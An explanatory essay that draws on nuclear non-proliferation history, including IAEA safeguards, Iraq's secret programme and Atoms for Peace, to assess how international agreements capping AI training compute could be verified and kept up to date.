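# A Verification Regime for AI Modelled on Nuclear Non-Proliferation

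## Nuclear safeguards and the basics of AI computing

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, export rules and alliances that states have used since the 1960s to try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Some researchers and company heads have proposed governing artificial intelligence in a similar way. The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in a 2023 memo, quoted in the magazine Asterisk, that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.

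The proposed regime would combine a body that inspects and reports with norms and penalties to discourage certain behaviour, and benefits for those who hold back. The nuclear regime has all of these. IAEA inspectors check more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. A state that seeks the bomb risks sanctions, the loss of nuclear trade and, in a few cases, air strikes. A state that forgoes it can expect help with civilian nuclear technology, as under the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, and allies of a great power have often received protection as well. No single organisation runs all of this. States handle punishment, while the IAEA, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verifies and then refers apparent violations to them, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

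### The bargain of 1968

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the different promises the two groups made.

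Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA checks on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from handing over such weapons or helping anyone else make them. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA checks apply to the material. Under Article IV, all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can should help others use it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

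The treaty was an unequal bargain, including on inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to open their nuclear industries. Under voluntary agreements, they offer some facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. An AI agreement that copied this feature would exempt the countries that train the most capable models, so the treaty is more useful as a guide to inspection methods than to which countries should be inspected.

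A state can also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea invoked this right in 2003. The parties agreed in 1995 to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, and 191 states now belong to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. They follow a yearly cycle, which the IAEA describes in a 2024 guide.

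Nuclear safeguards begin with a declaration in which the state reports what nuclear material it holds. The state also gives notice before moving material across borders and submits the design of each facility. Most of the information the IAEA uses comes from the state under inspection, and the rest of the process tests that information.

Each facility then takes stock. Operators count and measure all their material and send in an itemised list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the entries: the type of material, its quantity, its exact location, its form (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any change since the last list. From these lists the agency draws up a material balance, which is ordinary bookkeeping:

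material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If a careful count finds 549 kg, somebody has to explain the missing kilogram. It may be measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone may have secretly removed it.

Inspectors visit the site to check that the recorded material exists. They compare the facility's own books with the state's reports, and both with what is in the building, a process the IAEA likens to a bank audit. They count and weigh items, point radiation detectors at closed containers and take small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. They also walk through the plant to check it against its declared design, looking for pipes and rooms the design doesn't show. They wipe surfaces for dust, since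 traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who comes and goes. In 2023 the agency had about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in place.

Analysts in Vienna then compare the state's declarations with the agency's own findings and any other information they can get, including commercial satellite images, scientific papers, trade data, and tips from other governments, though tips make up a very small part of the total. When the accounts disagree, the agency raises the discrepancy with the state and follows up.

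At the end of the cycle the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each state. The stronger one, called the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while the weaker one covers only *declared* material. For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's board, and was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the same checks. After half a century of practice, the broader conclusion therefore covers about two states in five. The agency could draw no conclusion about some material in Iran because its inspectors could not reach it. For 2024 it had also declined to judge 15 states that still used an outdated form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material.

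In 2023 the agency's safeguards department employed 848 people, who carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. The department had a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in voluntary contributions. Building a single large AI data centre costs several times as much.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha research centre. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), a chief inspector's first-hand account, puts these areas at not much more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that makes a bomb possible.

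Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear holdings and gave IAEA teams, on paper, unlimited access. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. At Tarmiya, which Iraq had described as a transformer factory, the first team noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. A defector then described a huge project using electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method the United States had used in the Second World War and later dropped. Reconnaissance photographs showed people digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be magnets from the project. On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound where they expected to find the equipment. Guards held them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other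 inspectors drove after the convoy and photographed it. Davis and Kay (1992), who both took part in these missions, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that they believed this was the first inspection without notice ever carried out.

In July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Davis and Kay estimated that the programme was worth perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years and employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That projection is generous to Iraqi engineering, because only 8 of the 70 separators planned for the main hall at Tarmiya were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay did not know whether the full set would ever have reached its design performance. But the programme was certainly large, and regular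 inspections had missed it.

The safeguards of the time applied to declared material, so nobody was responsible for looking for undeclared material. The IAEA could have called for a special inspection but had never done so anywhere, and no NPT member had asked for one in Iraq. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Outside experts missed Iraq's programme too, since most considered electromagnetic separation obsolete and no export rule covered its components, which were ordinary laboratory goods. An AI inspectorate that watched only for today's way of building models would similarly risk missing models built in other ways.

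The agency's members responded in stages. From the end of 1993 the IAEA used its existing powers more fully, for example by sampling dust and studying satellite images. Other steps needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its basic agreement. A state with the protocol in force must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and may take samples outside declared locations. The aim of these changes was to move from auditing facilities to judging whether the agency's picture of a country as a whole made sense.

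The basic agreement and Additional Protocol together seem to have worked well so far, but the evidence is thin. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, though every such weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Baker found no known major failure of the two combined. But few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, and the record cannot include violations that nobody has discovered. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state planning to cheat has good reason not to join. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements, of which 144 had a protocol in force and 47 did not.

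### Why only nine states have the bomb

Inspection explains less of the limited spread of nuclear weapons than its place in the treaty suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five recognised by the treaty, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that the forecasters went wrong by treating the obstacles as technical. Even poor countries could build a bomb if they accepted the cost, but most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

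Robichaud names four factors that were decisive in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers offered their allies security guarantees on condition that they gave up nuclear ambitions, which reduced the allies' need for a bomb. After India's 1974 test, exporters tightened their controls, first with a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and then through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states with common guidelines. States that sought nuclear weapons faced pressure ranging from sanctions to Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq (1981) and Syria (2007). Finally, the great majority of governments came to see seeking nuclear weapons as unacceptable, a norm that Robichaud thinks may matter most.

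It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, since they arrived together and strengthened one another. The effect of the norm is the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish a government that wants no bomb on principle from one that wants no bomb because it trusts its American ally. Pressure may have encouraged weapons programmes as well as discouraged them. According to Davis and Kay, Iraqi officials told inspectors that the Israeli strike of 1981 led them to start the secret enrichment programme, though once the programme was discovered, the officials had an interest in blaming someone else.

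Two further points in Robichaud's essay bear on AI. The non-proliferation regime at first had large gaps in its membership and no effective verification, and it took roughly three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discoveries in Iraq, to reach its current form. AI policy may not have decades to spare. The regime also did far more to limit the number of nuclear-armed states than to restrain those already armed. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 weapons between them.

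### What there is to count in AI

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored on a computer. Training is the calculation that sets the weights. The developer feeds the model a vast amount of text or other data and has it predict what comes next, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. One answer takes very little calculation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs a great deal.

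Both jobs run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, that models require. People often state the size of a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. Large developers install thousands of chips in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, and link them with fast cables so that they can work together on one model. *Compute* can mean either the stock of chips or the amount of calculation they do.

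The unit for that amount is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision usual in training, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. So 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) deliver

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

One can reach the same total from the model's side. A standard approximation puts the calculation at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 330 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

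6 × 330 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector can use the two sums like a material balance, by checking whether they agree. If the chips could have done 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the declared model accounts for only half of them, the operator would need to explain the rest. The margin of error is much wider than in weighing uranium, because developers achieve a different share of a chip's maximum speed on different jobs, and some models use only part of their weights for each token.

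Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Computing on that scale is an industrial undertaking and hard to conceal. The threshold could be set much higher, since development of the most advanced models was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Anything below the threshold is not covered, including small specialised models and limited use of a powerful one.

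### Four questions for any AI regime

For verification, Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to computing. The operator, the company or state that runs a data centre, first declares what chips it has and what it did with them. The inspector must then answer four questions.

1. Did the operator do the declared work as claimed? A company might report training one model when it had trained another.
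2. Does the declared work meet the rule? An honest declaration can still describe a breach, for example the release of a model that lacked a required safety test.
3. Is all use of known data centres accounted for? An operator might declare a building and its chips correctly, and keep quiet about a second training run on them at night.
4. Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips under one owner's control?

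If the inspector can answer all four questions satisfactorily, compliance follows, because the declared uses obey the rule and there are no others. Iraq failed on the nuclear versions of the last two. Tarmiya was a hidden site, and at Tuwaitha Iraqi scientists secretly used a declared, regularly inspected reactor to make a few grams of plutonium, partly from a fuel bundle intended only for display.

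A cheater needs only one weak spot, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest of the four checks. An inspectorate that detects nine in ten false declarations, rule breaches and unreported runs, but only two in ten hidden data centres, gives a well-informed cheater an 80 per cent chance of success. Spending more on the other three checks would barely change that. The estimate assumes that hiding a data centre costs the cheater no more than the alternatives, which will often be untrue. It also leaves out a cheater who splits a forbidden training run, doing part in the slack of a declared data centre and the rest in a hidden one, with each part too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a margin, such as setting each check's threshold at half the agreement's limit.

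## Choosing a rule that can be checked

Inspectors need a rule to check against, and the negotiators of the NPT could base theirs on a convenient distinction between materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, while most power stations run on uranium too weakly enriched to explode. AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material, and the same model can draft letters for a company and plan supplies for an army. Some critics conclude that the nuclear comparison fails for this reason, regardless of how inspection would work.

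### The dispute over the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn make the fullest case against the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that nuclear technology has one overriding strategic use, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A bomb also requires scarce materials that suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that they are close enough, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, the incentive for Chinese firms to make their own, and better methods that reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They see the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something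 nobody else can get.

Klyman and Piliero's main concern in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is that AI has no clear line between civil and military use. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can offer fuel to partners that agree to do neither. AI has no comparable step to rule out, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Private companies also do most of the development, and in 2023 they built 51 notable models while governments built two.

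Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, expect IAEA-style safeguards to fail for AI because software leaves nothing comparable to the tiny traces that can reveal secret nuclear work. They also saw no hard scientific evidence in 2023 that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima had shown that nuclear weapons did.

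These arguments are persuasive about finished models. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and a handful of chips can run it. But Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Klyman and Piliero accept this part of the nuclear comparison. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the supply.

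The critics' argument is therefore strongest against rules about possession. The NPT forbids most states to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would do better to forbid training certain models than possessing them, because nobody could confirm that a state had kept no copy of an existing model. Horowitz and Kahn would reply that chips may not stay scarce, or that training may not always require so many. This is a serious objection, and it limits how long any rule based on chips can be relied on.

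The critics prefer other models, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate science panel and the US Food and Drug Administration. The first two are international bodies that set common standards or pool evidence. They would help states that already want safe AI, but they were not designed to catch a state that agrees to a limit and secretly breaks it.

The comparison can also be defended without claiming that the two technologies are alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some use concepts such as deterrence to identify where AI differs. Others collect warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work, because it seemed likely to lock in American dominance, and an AI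 agreement that froze one country's lead might well be rejected for the same reason. Others use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered similarly radical ideas before. Hatz makes a good case for studying the history, though none of this shows that an AI inspectorate would work.

In a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Hickey stresses "distinguishability", meaning that inspectors must be able to tell what the rules permit from what they forbid. Proposed AI rules vary widely in how well they meet this test.

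### Four kinds of rule

The least demanding rule is a duty to give notice before a large training run. Klyman and Piliero take the idea from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. An inspector needs a record of how operators used their large clusters, and enough knowledge of other sites to be confident that nobody began a run unannounced, but does not need to see the model, its training data or its code. Giving notice does not restrain anyone by itself, but it produces a declaration that others can test. A domestic version, a US executive order, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the Trump administration revoked it in 2025.

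A second approach is to require safety tests before a company releases a model. The inspector needs access to the model and, later, a way to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed. Tests come closest to measuring what people fear, which is what a model can do, but they happen only after the model has been built. If a model fails, its developer can promise to delete it, but Barnett points out that other states may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone. A developer could also keep a dangerous model unreleased and use it for its own research. Pre-deployment tests work better for a national regulator with legal power over a company than for two rival governments.

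To verify a cap on training compute, inspectors need different evidence. They need to know how many chips there are, how long the chips ran, and whether they were training a model or only running one. They can measure this while knowing very little about the model itself. This makes the rule simpler, but it also means that a cap treats a harmless large model and a dangerous one alike unless the agreement makes exceptions.

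Finally, states could ban specific behaviours. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar pledge on using AI in influence campaigns. Such a rule doesn't become outdated when developers change how they build models. But to check compliance directly, inspectors would have to read private and military traffic to see what users asked a model to do and for what purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. In practice, states would have to infer a breach from its effects, after the harm had occurred.

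A suspicious rival can check the cap more easily than any other rule that restrains development. Advance notice is the natural step before the cap, since both rely on the same chip count and usage records.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China, with the goal that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours a long halt to the development of more capable AI.

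The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. They would have liked to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit the amount of computation as a stand-in. Nuclear negotiators made a similar substitution in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. They wanted to hinder the development of more destructive warheads, so they capped the yield of underground tests, which instruments can estimate, at 150 kilotons.

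A legal presumption connects the draft's measurable training limits to its goal. If anyone breaks those limits without authorisation, the other parties assume they were trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

The definitions close the obvious loopholes. A "training run" includes later adjustment of a model as well as its first training, so developers cannot avoid the rule by relabelling the work. Developers can also speed up training by using less precise arithmetic, with fewer digits per number, so the draft counts operations either as performed or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher.

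The limit on calculation needs a matching limit on chips because inspectors cannot watch every computer. Under the draft, any linked group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would take 18 days and five years.

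Compliance with the rule now depends on two factual claims: no group of chips above the limit exists outside declared sites, and no declared site has trained a model beyond the permitted amount. Inspectors can check both without agreeing on what superintelligence is. For example, finding one undeclared hall of chips above the limit would disprove the first claim. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly identifies unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as what an inspectorate would have to detect.

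### The thresholds on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found that four specify thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals published in 2025 by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Two of the four also limit computing speed, in operations per second. The table converts those limits into H100s, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

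| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or licence needed above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
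| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

The highest cap in these bans is a thousand times the lowest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the two lower caps would forbid what leading companies already do, while the two higher ones would allow one more tenfold increase. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a developer would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year and a half.

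Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they wanted a buffer in case training methods improved. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a precedent for limits below existing levels by requiring the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But the low cap has a serious drawback, since between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. They include DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

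The choice of number also determines how quickly inspectors must work. With H100s again at 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. An inspector who visited every three months would arrive at least three times during the run at the smaller site, but the whole run at the larger site could fit between two visits. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 chips would reach it in about three days and 100,000 chips in seven hours. A low cap therefore requires continuous monitoring of large data centres, and the yearly stocktaking used in nuclear safeguards would be useless. The MIRI draft provides for close monitoring even of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the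 work in writing before it starts, and the operator must let them see the code and data under supervision.

Limiting a cluster's speed lengthens the time it needs to reach a cap on total computation. If no cluster may exceed 10,000 H100s, as Miotti and colleagues propose, a single cluster needs almost eight years to reach their cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed limit is then the main constraint in practice, as long as operators cannot combine several clusters. The same run takes 290 days under Aguirre's looser limit.

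### Why a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold is meant to keep some level of capability out of reach, but the amount of computation needed for a given level keeps falling, for three main reasons.

The first is better training, through improved algorithms and cleaner or more relevant data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on a standard test of knowledge.

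Capability can also come from extra calculation after training. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons at length before it answers, can outperform one that answers at once. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that works longer on each answer. Developers have already moved in this direction. *AI software progress*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. Neither the revoked American order nor the EU's AI Act counts calculation done at inference. Barnett notes, however, that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, operators may need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

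The third reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so avoids much of the compute used to train the original. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for about 3 per cent of the compute. Adapting an existing model can take even less, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A cap that covers only new models would miss most of this training, so the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

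Smaller developers seem to benefit from all three. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet on Epoch AI's index of model capability, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in early 2026.

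Researchers disagree widely about the overall rate. The usual reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method. Ho has since given a much higher figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which also accounts for later-stage training. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). To show the effect on a threshold, the last column below gives the time each rate implies until a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁴.

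| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 data | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 data | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

MIRI's figure is the most alarming and comes from an institute that wants a halt, but it measures the right thing for a treaty, which is how little compute anyone needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Its weakness is that it fits a line to the few models that set a new efficiency record at each level. Ho warns that such lines can rest on a handful of points and have sometimes implied absurd rates, of 30,000-fold a year and far beyond. The alternative, a statistical model of the whole field, can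 also mislead. Ho's earlier work falsely assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that this might have overstated growth rates as much as ninefold. A treaty designer could reasonably plan for the compute needed to fall tenfold each year and prepare for a faster fall.

A cap might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a ban on larger scale would slow some of that progress. Inventing new methods also takes computing power for experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*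 (2025) points out. But the comparison only went up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest current runs use a hundred million times as much. Developers could also still use better data and distillation under a cap.

### Keeping the number up to date

Any agreement with a threshold therefore needs a way to lower it. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the number immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The head can act quickly enough, because even at MIRI's highest rate a month of progress cuts the compute needed by less than a third. However, the approval requirement gives each government a veto over every tightening, even when its own companies are about to benefit from the looser number. A treaty could instead lower the threshold each year on a fixed schedule unless both governments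 agree to hold it, but the rule would then tighten even if progress had stalled.

Whoever revises the cap also needs evidence, and the draft's band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is partly meant to provide it. Training in that band is legal, but inspectors see the methods and can have the resulting models tested. If those models improve faster than expected, the cap is too high.

Lowering the cap on training also means lowering the limit on unregistered chips. If 16 H100s is the right limit today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the limit should be about five chips after one year and about two after the second. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the limit should drop below two chips within the first year. Inspectors would have many more small sites to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a verification regime to fail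 as thresholds are lowered. Eventually the rule would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try.

They would slow the decline itself by restricting research. Larger permitted training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance the field. Barnett thinks some such limits would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. These restrictions go well beyond anything in the NPT, and they are harder to check than a count of chips because people can develop ideas without a dedicated facility. Interviews would also become less effective as AI systems took over more of the research.

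An outdated threshold is less dangerous if it only triggers scrutiny than if it triggers a ban. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible systemic risk by default and gives its developer extra duties. If that threshold is too low, companies do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban set too low stops useful work and adds to the pressure to abandon the agreement. Ansari also regards training thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but insufficient on their own. Governments that do not yet trust each other or their own estimates would risk less by requiring advance notice of training above a low threshold than by banning it above any threshold now proposed.

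## What states could be offered in exchange for restraint

Even a duty to give notice of large training runs is a sacrifice, since rivals learn from each notice how far a country has got, and a cap is a much greater one. Governments will want something in return. The nuclear precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with dozens of countries from the 1950s.

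### Atoms for Peace

In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for farming, medicine and especially electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower did not say what recipients would owe in return, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection.

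This fuel bank never came about, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Nuclear Power Bargain*. The United States instead made conditional deals with individual countries. A 1954 change in American law allowed nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Recipients of reactors or fuel usually also had to keep accounts, admit inspectors and return used fuel, which contains plutonium, to American plants for processing.

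The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* describes how the United States promoted the offer eagerly but enforced its conditions loosely. Within a year of the speech, it had agreements with more than two dozen countries and was training foreign scientists. American officials feared losing influence to Moscow, particularly in India. In 1955 they sold India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor that was still four years from completion, and by 1974 they had provided more than $93 million in loans and grants. They refused some Indian requests, including one for a power reactor without safeguards and one for data on the effects of nuclear explosions, but they never suspected that Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, was trying to produce weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology and materials it had gathered under Atoms for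 Peace. Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help to military use.

However, the programme produced the IAEA and the idea of safeguards, and the NPT grew out of it. The Arms Control Association also credits these tools with exposing and stopping diversions in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan.

Scholars have since tried to measure whether civilian help made countries more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they disagree. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

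*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states that had received "sensitive" nuclear help were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar states that had not. Sensitive help meant weapon designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Help with building reactors was associated with a lower risk in some versions of the analysis, and Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working. However, the eightfold figure rests on very few cases. Of the nine states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help first, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Kroenig removed any two of the three.

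The main reply to the pessimists is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller looked at power reactors that countries had built or begun, whereas many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied were with countries that never started one. In any year, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of launching a weapons programme, against 0.25 per cent for a country without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the comparison, to 0.51 against 0.20 per cent, but that gap shrinks after controlling for wealth and industrial capacity. None of Miller's nine main statistical models showed a clear effect in either direction, though weapons programmes are so rare that the models could easily have missed a modest one.

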